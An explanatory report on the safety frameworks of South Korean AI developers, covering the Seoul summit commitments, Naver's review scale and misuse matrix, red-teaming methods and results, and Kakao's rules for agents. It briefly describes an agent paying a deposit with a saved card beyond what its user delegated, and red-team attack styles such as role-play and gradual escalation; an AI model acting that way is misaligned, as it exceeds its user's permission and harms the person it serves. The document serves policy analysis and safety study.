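# AI safety frameworks of South Korean developers: Naver, Samsung, Kakao and LG

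## What Korean companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

South Korea's largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they look for dangers in their AI systems and what they do about those they find. These frameworks began with the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted jointly as a sequel to the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

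Companies made two sets of voluntary promises in Seoul. On 21 May, 16 organisations, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which concern severe risks from the most capable AI. The next day, 14 companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader and looser promise of responsible AI. Naver and Samsung joined this pledge too, along with Kakao and LG AI Research. Legal duties came later, when South Korea's framework law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026.

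### The companies and their models

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine. Its subsidiary Naver Cloud develops the large language model HyperCLOVA X, which has several offshoots by late 2026. *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, ZDNet Korea, 2026) lists a search model that has powered Naver's AI Tab since June, a small model called SEED 4B that can run on drones and tactical vehicles, and a cybersecurity model that Naver Cloud began building in September under a science ministry project. In June, Naver Cloud was working on a version of HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), according to 현 (2026) in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*. Naver plans to release an app by the end of the year that makes bookings and purchases for users on its own and outside websites, according to 이데일리's *네이버, 개인형 AI 에이전트 앱 연내 출시* (2026).

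Samsung Electronics is important in AI mostly because of its memory chips, but it has also had its own generative models, called Gauss, since 2023. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, addressed the Seoul summit by video and, according to Asiae's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, called for a global discussion of how to minimise the misuse of AI and maximise its benefits.

Kakao owns KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use, and develops a family of models called Kanana. On 28 August 2026 the government picked Kakao's consortium, along with those of the telecom companies SK Telecom and KT, to run a public service of chatbots and AI agents built on Korean models. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026) reports that the science ministry's budget plan for 2027 set aside 250 billion won for the service, which officials estimate is enough for about 10 million users a day. A Kakao service could therefore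 reach a very large number of people even if no Kakao model comes near the frontier.

LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, entered its main model, K-EXAONE 2.0, in a government competition in the summer of 2026. The laboratory's co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said afterwards that LG had to make the model much larger to compete with the world's best, and acknowledged that the gains since the previous round might look modest (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*).

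That competition is the sovereign foundation-model programme, which the government started in 2025 to develop strong general-purpose models in Korea. The state supplies the competing teams with computing power and eliminates some of them at each stage. Of the five original teams, Naver Cloud and the developer NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. The startup Motif Technologies then joined, but was eliminated on 18 August. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, put their support for the second half of the year at about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

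Reports differ on when the government will choose the last two. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, expected the choice by the end of 2026. 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다*, a question-and-answer piece published the same day, wrote that it would follow a third evaluation in February 2027. The later date is more likely, since the September report on the ministry's budget also placed that evaluation in early 2027.

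Safety is a small part of the scoring. In the August round, 15 of the 100 points came from a benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency, a state body, and safety and reliability were two of the benchmark's seven fields (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*). If the seven fields counted equally, those two were worth about four points together. The expert panel, which could award up to 35 points, probably mattered more to LG. The panel gave LG its highest mark, and the ministry specifically praised the model's reliability and risk management.

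The August round also gives the best measure of how far Korean models trail the strongest ones. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and other skills into one index. Motif's model scored 47 on it, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, according to 서 (2026), in *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'*. The ministry said that Motif's score placed it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Motif's team then lost its place in the programme. Naver, Samsung and Kakao had no model in the comparison.

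Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said in August that the gap to the top had narrowed since the first round. But in an October interview, Ryu told reporters that it was unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and that Korea could instead aim for a model close to China's best open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*).

Even that requires a new, much larger project. The government has planned to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in it from 2027, mostly for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips, and wants private investors to match the sum. The money was to come through a new "future response" fund, as 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September. On 2 December the National Assembly approved the fund but cut its spending by 6.4 trillion won, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과* (2026).

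### What a framework and a threshold do

A frontier safety framework covers the most capable AI models and the most serious harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The key part of a framework is the threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the company must act.

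Suppose a company worries that its model could help an untrained person make a nerve agent. It decides in advance that a model able to guide such a person through the synthesis is too dangerous to release without safeguards. Before release, testers try to get that help from the model. If they fail, the company can release it. If they succeed, the company must add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks such requests, and test again. If the testers can still get that help, the company does not release the model.

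Thresholds are valuable in large part because the company sets them before it knows whether its next model will cross them and before it has a launch date to protect. A framework without thresholds can describe careful testing, but it leaves the company free to release a model whatever the tests show.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The text above them commits each signatory to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Naver published its first framework within a month of signing, and Samsung responded with a company-wide procedure.

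The signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An assessment has to cover what the model can do, the setting in which it will run and how well the safeguards work. Companies should also consider the results of evaluations by outside evaluators and by their home government, which for Naver and Samsung is South Korea's.

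Each company also has to set a threshold at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models are to it. The company has to explain how it arrived at the threshold and give specific examples of situations it would not tolerate. It may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. A bare promise to avoid "unacceptable harm" does not meet this condition, because nobody could test a model against it.

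A company must explain how it will keep risk below its thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting the weights of an unreleased model from theft. It must also set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strictest promise in the text, and it covers development as well as release, so a company could have to abandon a model halfway through training.

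The other paragraphs concern accountability. Companies promise to keep investing in their methods, to assign responsibility and resources internally, and to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but should still share these with trusted bodies such as their home government. They also have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society or the public help assess the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

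In addition to the eight paragraphs, the signatories agree to follow a list of existing good practices. These include internal and external red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave badly), protection against cyberattacks and disloyal staff, rewards for people who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

Under the Commitments, each company chooses its own threshold, decides which outside results to consider and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may change its approach later if it says so publicly and gives its reasons. No outside body can order a signatory to stop. But once a company has published a threshold that others can check, it is much harder for it to release a model that crosses that threshold without anyone noticing.

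Every mention of a model in the Commitments refers only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform many different kinds of task and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. On a strict reading, Naver and Samsung may never have built a model to which the promises on testing and thresholds apply, since the best Korean model in the August 2026 comparison ranked tenth. One argument against this reading is that both companies also promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, which would have been pointless if the framework covered none of their own models.

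Another problem with defining frontier AI by comparison with rival models is that an unchanged model drops out of the definition as the best models improve, though it can do as much harm as before. A 2026 Korean model could be more capable than any that existed when the companies signed and still not count as frontier AI.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The companies announced the pledge at the AI Global Forum, the summit's companion event on 22 May. Lee Jong-ho, then minister of science, called it "a voluntary commitment" to developing AI responsibly and sharing its benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. The computer scientist Andrew Ng spoke next and argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, as Asiae's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reported. His approach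 differs from that of the previous day's Commitments, which attach duties to the model.

About a third of the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) concerns safety. The companies commit to "robust internal governance and risk management policies" for identifying and evaluating risks, feeding the results of internal evaluations back into model development, and monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They also promise to work on watermarks and similar methods of marking AI-generated content. The rest of the pledge covers innovation and inclusion: support for small firms and startups, training for specialists, computing resources for universities and developing countries, and services for vulnerable groups.

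A company could build a serious safety procedure on those lines, but the pledge contains no threshold, no promise to withhold a model, no duty to publish a framework and no deadline. It mentions the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments in only one sentence, where the companies "recognize" them along with a United Nations resolution and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The companies add that they will work towards responsible AI "in line with these initiatives", which falls well short of signing the Commitments. Kakao and LG never promised thresholds, so a framework without them does not break any promise they made in Seoul.

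| Korean company | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | Seoul AI Business Pledge, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | Yes | Yes |
| Kakao | No | Yes |
| LG AI Research | No | Yes |
| SK Telecom | No | Yes |
| KT | No | Yes |

Six foreign companies joined both: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had agreed to the Commitments by 7 February 2025, but the four remaining Korean companies had not. Two of those four, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, now lead teams in the state's programme for sovereign models, while Naver, which signed the Commitments, is not part of it.

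All four main companies already had ethics principles by May 2024. Kakao published a charter on the ethics of algorithms in 2018, Naver published AI principles in 2021 and LG did so in 2022. Samsung had principles of fairness, transparency and accountability. These were short statements of values, with no tests or stopping points.

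## Naver's first framework, June 2024

Naver was the first of these companies to go beyond a statement of values. On 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, it published its AI Safety Framework. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. The framework's two main tools are a scale that sets how often Naver reviews its models for signs that people could lose control of them, and a matrix for deciding whether to release a system that people could misuse. Naver replaced the framework in July 2026.

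The framework exists in Korean and English, and the two texts sometimes differ on important points. The copies on Naver's website are later reissues, since their covers name an AI Safety Center that Naver founded in March 2026. But the scale and the matrix are probably original, because Naver's English web version of 7 August 2024 has them in the same form (Naver, 2024).

### The two risks

In its English text, Naver (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The Korean text explains this as a future in which people can no longer influence AI systems. Neither version counts the automation that current AI makes possible as loss of control.

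Naver sounds more worried about loss of control in the English text than in the Korean one. In English, it describes the concern that AI could "spiral out of human control" at its present pace, and says it takes this seriously. In Korean, it writes that this risk does not grow steadily as performance improves. It mentions a view that the risk could arise once AI is advanced enough, and promises to keep checking because society is concerned. If the Korean text is right, the danger could appear quite suddenly. That is a good reason to review models at fixed intervals, but it makes growth in performance a poor warning sign.

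Misuse means using an AI system for a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend, such as developing biochemical weapons. According to the Korean text, this risk exists however advanced the system is, which may be why Naver judges the risk by a system's purpose and need for safeguards rather than by its capabilities. This approach is questionable for weapons. Measuring capabilities is important because a model with very little knowledge of chemistry cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, whatever the user intends.

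The framework also mentions the technical limitations of today's AI, but neither tool deals with them. In *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, posted on 19 August 2024, Naver (2024) called these limitations the "first and most immediate" challenge. Its examples were false answers, biased training data, hate speech and copyright. Most of the safety tests Naver has published are about such problems.

### The scale for loss of control

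The scale sorts AI systems into three classes and sets a review schedule for each.

| Class | Naver's description | Review for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Very large AI systems | None |
| Frontier AI | The most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years | Every three months, or when performance has risen sixfold |
| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided when their capabilities are clearer |

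Naver does not define performance. It suggests the amount of computing used in training as an indicator, since larger models usually perform better.

This indicator makes it possible to calculate how often the sixfold rule would apply. If the training compute of a company's best model grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln 6 / ln g years to grow sixfold. When compute quadruples every year, this takes 1.79 / 1.39 = 1.29 years, or about 15.5 months, during which five quarterly reviews take place. Even at tenfold growth a year, it takes more than nine months. Under steady growth, the sixfold rule would apply before a quarterly review only if compute rose sixfold within three months, or 1,296-fold over a year.

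The rule therefore makes a difference only when a single new model is much larger than the last. This could well have happened at Naver. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a paper by Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X team, describes a model with about 32 billion parameters, and by June 2026 Naver Cloud was working on one with 500 billion. If Naver trained the larger model on the same amount of text and used all its parameters for every word, training would take about 16 times as much compute. The rule would then require an immediate review, which would otherwise have come at most three months later.

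The review schedule does not depend on release dates. If Naver launched a model with five times the compute of its predecessor a week after a quarterly review, the public could use it for almost three months before the next one. The framework does call for a review after "major performance improvements", but the only figure it gives for what counts as major is sixfold. Compute is also an incomplete indicator, since developers can improve a model considerably with better data, further fine-tuning or access to software tools, none of which needs much extra computing.

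Naver probably took its two numbers from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published a month earlier. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, the computing used and algorithmic improvements.

DeepMind first lists critical capability levels, at which a model could be dangerous without safeguards. One is the ability to give a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat. Another is the ability to acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind then designs early-warning tests that a model should pass at least a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, before it reaches a critical level. This safety margin is the same as the interval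 between tests. If a model passes the tests before the safeguards are ready, DeepMind pauses work on it or takes further precautions, such as more precise tests.

Naver adopted DeepMind's practice of reviewing models at set intervals, but not its capability levels. Naver's framework does not name any test of dangerous capabilities, or any result that would count as a warning. It also does not specify what Naver must do if a review finds that people could lose control of a model. DeepMind has since revised its own framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

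### The matrix for misuse

Naver's matrix classifies systems by whether their purpose is general or special, and whether their need for safety guardrails is low or high. The matrix is more practical because it attaches an action to each result.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: release the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold the system until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
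| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open the system only to authorised users | High risk: "Do not deploy AI systems" |

An assistant that answers the public's questions on any subject has a general purpose, so it belongs in the top row. Staff from several departments estimate how likely it is to cause harm at each stage of its life cycle. If they find little risk, Naver releases the assistant and keeps monitoring it. If they find that it will explain how to make a toxic gas at home, Naver withholds it, trains it to refuse such requests and releases it only after judging that the risk has fallen far enough. Naver must also ensure that a general-purpose system does not display abilities meant for special fields.

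A model that designs molecules for drug companies would belong in the bottom row, because the framework gives biochemistry as its example of a special field. If Naver thinks the model needs few guardrails, it offers it only to qualified users. If the model can design poisons as easily as medicines, and Naver concludes that it needs strong guardrails, Naver does not deploy it. Naver writes that such cases may exist "in theory".

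The Korean text describes this special field as the development of biochemical substances, as does Naver's English press release from the day of publication. The framework's English text uses "biochemical weaponization", which is almost certainly a mistranslation, as it would mean that Naver could supply a weapons tool to authorised users.

A more serious problem is that Naver does not explain what makes the need for guardrails high. If the need depends on how dangerous a model would be without any safety training, almost every chatbot has a high need. If it depends on how much danger remains after that training, Naver can move a system from the right-hand column to the left by adding safeguards. The top row clearly allows this, while the bottom row seems to rule it out. But according to the press release, Naver withholds systems that need extensive safety measures until the risk is low enough,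 "regardless of their intended use". It is therefore unclear whether the strictest cell is a permanent ban or a pause.

This cell is the closest thing to a threshold in Naver's first framework. The Commitments require a threshold that people can check a model against, which seems hard to do here. Two employees could disagree about whether the drug-design model has a high need for guardrails, and the framework includes no test to settle it. The matrix also governs only release, although Naver promised in Seoul to stop developing a model if it could not make the risk tolerable. The framework has no measures against the theft of model weights, which the Commitments also cover.

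The matrix works best for systems that Naver runs on its own servers. Naver released HyperCLOVA X 32B Think as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it elsewhere. Naver cannot monitor those copies as it would its own service, limit them to qualified users or take them back if it later discovers a danger. The framework has no separate rule for open-weight models, although a cautious company would require much lower risk before releasing one than before launching a chatbot.

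### Who decides

Three bodies handle risks under the framework. The Future AI Center brings together staff from different departments to discuss risks at the working level. A risk management working group decides which of these risks to report to the board of directors. The board makes the final decisions through its risk management committee.

If a tester finds that a new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous bacterium, the tester's team raises this at the Future AI Center. The working group then considers whether the finding is serious enough for the board, and if it is, the board decides what to do. It is good that directors make the final decision, not the team that built the model. However, the board depends on the working group to pass on the right cases, and the framework does not list any findings that the group must report. It also sets no deadline for a decision and does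 not specify whether a launch must wait for one.

Naver set up the Future AI Center under its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, on 1 January 2024 to advance the company's AI technology and make it safer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. These goals can conflict. Reporting directly to the chief executive gives safety staff influence, but the center also has a reason to favor releasing new models.

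Naver already had a procedure for individual services, the Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC), introduced in 2022. Under CHEC, teams discuss the social effects of a service with advisers while planning it. Park Woo Chul, a Naver attorney, presented the procedure at the United Nations in Geneva in December 2024. In its account of the event, Naver (2024) contrasted CHEC's two-way discussions with "unilateral inspections". Holding these discussions during planning may help teams catch problems when they are easier to fix. But a service can't fail a consultation as it can fail a test, and Naver's account includes no case in which CHEC stopped a launch. In the framework, Naver planned to build the new rules into CHEC.

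### Whether HyperCLOVA X is a frontier model

The review schedule applies to frontier AI, but the framework does not assign Naver's own main model, HyperCLOVA X, to any class. In its August 2024 post, Naver called the model "a frontier AI model" and, in the same sentence, the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model. The English version of the scale sets a review every three months for frontier AI and none for hyperscale AI. The Korean table of review dates omits hyperscale AI.

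In 2024 Naver had some grounds for the frontier label. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), which Naver Cloud published that April, compared the larger of its two models with OpenAI's GPT-4 on four sets of tests. Naver's model averaged 67.4, against 67.1 for GPT-4. It led by 81.4 to 72.0 on the two Korean sets and trailed by 53.4 to 62.1 on the two English ones. For Korean speakers, it was arguably as good as any model then available.

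By January 2026 the label was much harder to defend. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* mostly compares Naver's model with open models of similar size. For agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps using tools, it adds two "strong frontier models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, as a realistic upper limit, so Naver's researchers clearly did not count their own model among the strongest. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 beat Naver's model on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. But Naver's model won the telecom tasks by 92 to 81 when GPT-5.1 also played the customer.

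Naver probably intended the 2024 schedule to cover HyperCLOVA X. Its second framework describes the first as a means of managing the risks "of frontier AI models" (Naver, 2026), and a schedule that covered only other companies' models would have been odd. A strict reader could still conclude that the schedule never applied to HyperCLOVA X, or that it stopped applying as other companies moved ahead. If HyperCLOVA X did count as frontier AI, eight quarterly reviews were due between June 2024 and July 2026.

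### What Naver has tested and published

Naver has had a red team since 2021, well before the framework, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. The 2024 technical report describes the team's method. A tester receives a topic, such as illegal activities, and a style of attack, such as role-playing or a question with a false premise. The tester talks to several versions of HyperCLOVA X at once and scores each answer. If no answer earns full marks, the tester writes a better one. The conversation continues from the most harmful answer for up to seven turns. Naver uses the scores and rewritten answers to train its models.

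Naver measured the results with 305 attack conversations, which it had adapted from an Anthropic collection and kept out of training. The attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the smaller HyperCLOVA X model and 7.4% against the larger one. Red-teamers also rated the models' answers to hostile prompts from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). The smaller model scored 4.2, about the same as GPT-4. The larger, stronger model scored 3.8, making it slightly less safe by both measures.

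Naver received more attention for a "harmlessness" score of 67.3, the highest among the models in that comparison. Naver calculated the score by multiplying a model's result on TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, by one minus its toxicity, which a separate program measured in the model's sentences about social groups. Naver's larger model scored 0.695 × (1 − 0.032) = 0.673, and Meta's LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.640 × (1 − 0.055) = 0.605. Toxicity was low for both, and about four-fifths of Naver's lead came from the quiz. The score is less informative than its name suggests, because neither part tests whether a model would refuse to help someone build a bomb.

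Naver's most original safety work concerns Korean society. Naver and its academic partners built three Korean datasets because tests written in the United States may, for example, miss prejudices that are common in Korea or ask about groups that few Koreans ever meet. SQuARe covers sensitive questions and acceptable answers to them, KoSBi covers social bias, and KoBBQ adapts an American bias test to Korea. Naver has applied the datasets to HyperCLOVA X and published them for others to use.

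A KoBBQ question describes a situation involving two people from different groups and asks, for instance, which of them did something wrong. Some questions are ambiguous because the text does not contain the answer, and the model should reply that it cannot tell. The larger HyperCLOVA X model was right on 74% of the ambiguous questions and 95% of the others. The other models in the comparison, all open except Naver's own smaller one, scored at most 43% on the ambiguous questions. However, most of the larger model's mistakes on those questions followed the stereotype about the groups.

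Outsiders have also tested HyperCLOVA X. On 11 April 2024, about 700 members of the public attacked models from the Korean companies Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and FortyTwoMaru in a red-teaming challenge hosted by the science ministry. The framework's English text presents this as Naver's own event, while the Korean text mentions the government and the other companies. The participants looked for seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks, bias, human rights violations, cyberattacks, illegal content, false information and inconsistent answers. Cyberattacks are the closest of these to the severe harms that the framework is about. By August 2024, Naver's own red team was regularly testing 14 areas, including hate speech, violence and copyright infringement. Naver also helped develop shared safety benchmarks that year through MLCommons, an industry consortium.

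Naver's later papers on its models give safety less space. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), on Naver's first model built for step-by-step reasoning, sums up the safety training in one sentence of its introduction, which mentions filtered data, red teaming and training to refuse. That sentence refers to Naver's ethics guidelines but not to its safety framework. The paper ends with a warning that harmlessness "cannot be fully guaranteed". *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, published half a year later, groups its benchmarks into text, vision and agent tasks, with no safety category, although the model's training did reward harmless answers.

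The agent results in that paper could have been useful in a review of loss of control, because a model that can carry out long computer tasks without help is harder to supervise than one that only answers questions. On Terminal Bench, which tests such tasks, Naver's model completed about 22%, roughly twice as many as the open models of similar size. It completed only 10% of a harder set. A reviewer could reasonably have taken these figures as evidence that the model was still far from escaping human control, but the paper presents them only as a measure of usefulness.

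Naver does not appear to have published the result of any quarterly review for loss of control. It may still have carried out the reviews, since the framework does not promise to publish the results. In Seoul, though, Naver agreed to report publicly on how it was keeping its commitments, and even a short notice that a review had found nothing would have helped. Naver now lists an "AI Safety Progress Report" among its regular publications on safety, but there seems to be no public copy. The nearest equivalent is the annual report of Naver's Self-Regulation Committee, set up in 2023 to protect users and business partners. Its second edition covers AI safety and online shopping, according to AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements*.

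## Kakao and Samsung: two company-wide procedures, 2024 to 2026

Kakao presented its safety procedure, the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (ASI), at its developer conference on 23 October 2024, four months after Naver published its own. The ASI covers AI systems from design and testing to monitoring and updates. Samsung followed in February 2025 with a five-page AI Safety Framework for AI on consumer devices. Both companies deal mainly with everyday harms such as bias, leaks of personal data and offensive content. Of the two, only Kakao's procedure includes an approval step that could stop a launch.

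### The Kakao AI Safety Initiative

The initiative consists of ethics principles, a cycle for managing risks and a review system. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*, it also covers harm from negligence and mistakes. It would apply, for example, if a Kakao employee accidentally left customers' phone numbers in a training dataset. This makes it broader than Naver's first framework, which dealt with loss of control and misuse.

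The ten principles in Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* concern social ethics, inclusion, human rights, non-discrimination, transparency, security, privacy, user protection, unintended social effects and users' autonomy. Kakao based them on its March 2023 guidelines and added the autonomy principle in 2024 to discourage people from depending too heavily on AI. The principles are too broad to serve as tests, and some have large exceptions. For example, Kakao promises to inform users about the risks of its AI, but only "to the extent that it does not impair corporate competitiveness".

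Kakao's risk cycle has three steps, identifying a risk, assessing it and responding to it, which are repeated throughout the system's life. Kakao classifies risks by their cause: technical risks come from the AI and ethical risks come from people. A chatbot that makes up the wrong dose of a medicine would presumably be a technical risk, and a user who makes a fake nude image of a classmate would be an ethical one. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Kakao could retrain the chatbot to be more accurate, but it would need a filter or a ban to stop the user. The distinction is harder to apply when a user asks how to make a toxic gas and the model explains it, because both contribute to the risk.

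This division resembles Naver's distinction between loss of control and misuse, but Kakao's technical risks are much more ordinary and can include a single wrong answer.

Kakao assesses risks to decide which to address first. Its description of the initiative includes no scale for these assessments and no score that would delay a service's release. Kim Kyung-hoon, Kakao's AI safety leader, described part of the process at the company's conference in October 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다* (2026). Staff used to give each model questions from a benchmark and score the answers by hand. As the number of models and services grew, Kakao built a platform for running these tests. Developers use the results as a reference, which suggests that no particular score blocks a release.

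### Whether Kakao can stop a launch

Kakao reviews risks at three levels: its AI Safety team, a company-wide risk management committee and the company's highest decision-making body. If a product team wanted to add a chatbot to KakaoTalk to answer teenagers' health questions, AI Safety would assess the risks and send the team its comments. The product team would then change the chatbot, perhaps by making it refer users to a doctor or a crisis line. Once AI Safety considered the remaining risk acceptable, it would report to the risk management committee, which has to approve the launch.

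A refusal at that point would stop or at least delay the chatbot. This decision is the strongest part of Kakao's procedure because people outside the product team make it. But Kakao's published descriptions do not define acceptable risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether the committee applied the same standard to two products or relaxed it when a launch was urgent.

The approval step also does not cover every service. ZDNet Korea reported that putting every service through the full process is difficult, and that Kakao issues guidelines to reduce risks in advance. These include rules for employees who use generative AI, advice on developing AI services and a safety checklist. Reserving the full review for the riskiest services would be reasonable, but the review's effectiveness would then depend heavily on how Kakao selects them.

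The checklist has applied more widely since 2024. It divides development into four stages (planning and design, data collection, building the model, and operation), and teams check whether they have considered seven subjects, including bias and transparency. They must go through it whenever they launch or update an AI service, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency*. This requirement makes it harder for teams to forget a risk, but they can still decide that a risk is small and go ahead.

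Even so, the approval step goes further than anything Kakao promised in Seoul, since the Business Pledge only required internal policies for managing risk.

### New rules for AI agents

Kakao revised its approach in October 2026 because of AI agents. Checking each answer is often enough for a chatbot, but an agent can write polite messages while doing something its user never wanted. For example, an agent asked to find a restaurant for six people might read a group chat to find the date, which the user has allowed, and then pay a deposit with a saved card without permission.

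Kim wants a system that checks at every step whether an agent has gone beyond what the user delegated to it. Kakao had not added such a system to its services in October, but Kim promised to do so as soon as possible. A second version of the initiative, ASI 2.0, sorts agent risks into three types, five risks and 12 more specific ones. Kakao is preparing guidelines on technical safeguards and separate test scenarios for the specific risks. The scenarios should make the assessments more consistent, since testers can put different agents through the same one.

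Kakao also replaced its ten principles with six, under the English acronym SPIRIT: safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency and reliability. A companion guide called NORMA covers how the company carries them out. Financial News's *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게* (2026) describes five areas in which Kakao looks for trouble:

- who is in control of the agent
- what goal it is pursuing
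- what permissions it has
- which data and other resources it draws on
- how it interacts with people and other systems

Kakao links these areas to safeguards such as human supervision, emergency controls and limits on data access. In the restaurant example, letting the agent search but not pay would have prevented the deposit. An emergency control would let someone stop the agent if it started booking tables at ten restaurants. Controlling an agent in this way is a much smaller problem than the loss of control in Naver's framework, but Kakao can test it on products it already sells.

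A new checklist turns the rules into a three-step procedure. A team describes its service, screens it for risks, and then checks and judges the necessary controls. Kakao planned to introduce the checklist by the end of 2026 and to include the risks to children listed in a classification used by the OECD and UNICEF. On 13 October the principles, guide and checklist were still in the last stage of review, according to ZDNet Korea's *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"* (2026). Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager in Kakao's AI safety team, said in the article that staff should decide during planning what data and permissions an agent needs, since those limits become the standard for tests before launch. Kakao would then have concrete limits to check an agent against, although each team would set its own.

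Seven outside advisers worked on Kakao's new rules. They probably included Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, who appears with six other outsiders in a photograph of the drafting group. The institute also tests Kakao's AI services jointly with the company. It has relevant expertise, but it is a less independent judge of Kakao's safety if its head helped write the company's rules.

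### AssurAI, a Korean safety benchmark

Kakao's main published tests use AssurAI, a set of Korean prompts for testing whether AI models give harmful answers. Kakao built it with the university KAIST, the Telecommunications Technology Association and others in a project for the science ministry. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssurAI* that most earlier safety datasets were in English and covered only text. They adapted 35 kinds of risk from two existing lists, choosing those relevant to Korea and practical to write prompts about, and grouped them into six categories.

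| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmful and violent content | Violent acts, weapons, support for terrorist groups |
| Interpersonal harm | Harassment, hate speech |
| Sensitive and adult content | Child sexual abuse, suicide and self-harm |
| Misinformation and manipulation | False information, interference in politics |
| Illegal and unethical activities | Discrimination, privacy violations, illegal drugs |
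| Socioeconomic and cognitive risks | Overreliance on AI, worse jobs |

The dataset has 11,480 items, of which 9,560 are text and the others concern images, video or audio. Specialists wrote roughly a tenth of the items as examples for the rest, and paid contributors produced the remainder on a crowdsourcing platform. Three people labelled each item independently, and experts checked for errors and bias. Some prompts are simple questions. Others give the model a role to play, present it as an expert or gradually lead the conversation towards a dangerous subject.

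Discrimination accounts for 1,000 items and privacy violations for 900, together about a sixth of the dataset. The researchers deliberately included more items on these subjects because both cover many different situations. If a tester averages the results of all items, a model's behaviour on these two subjects will affect its score much more than its behaviour on subjects with few items.

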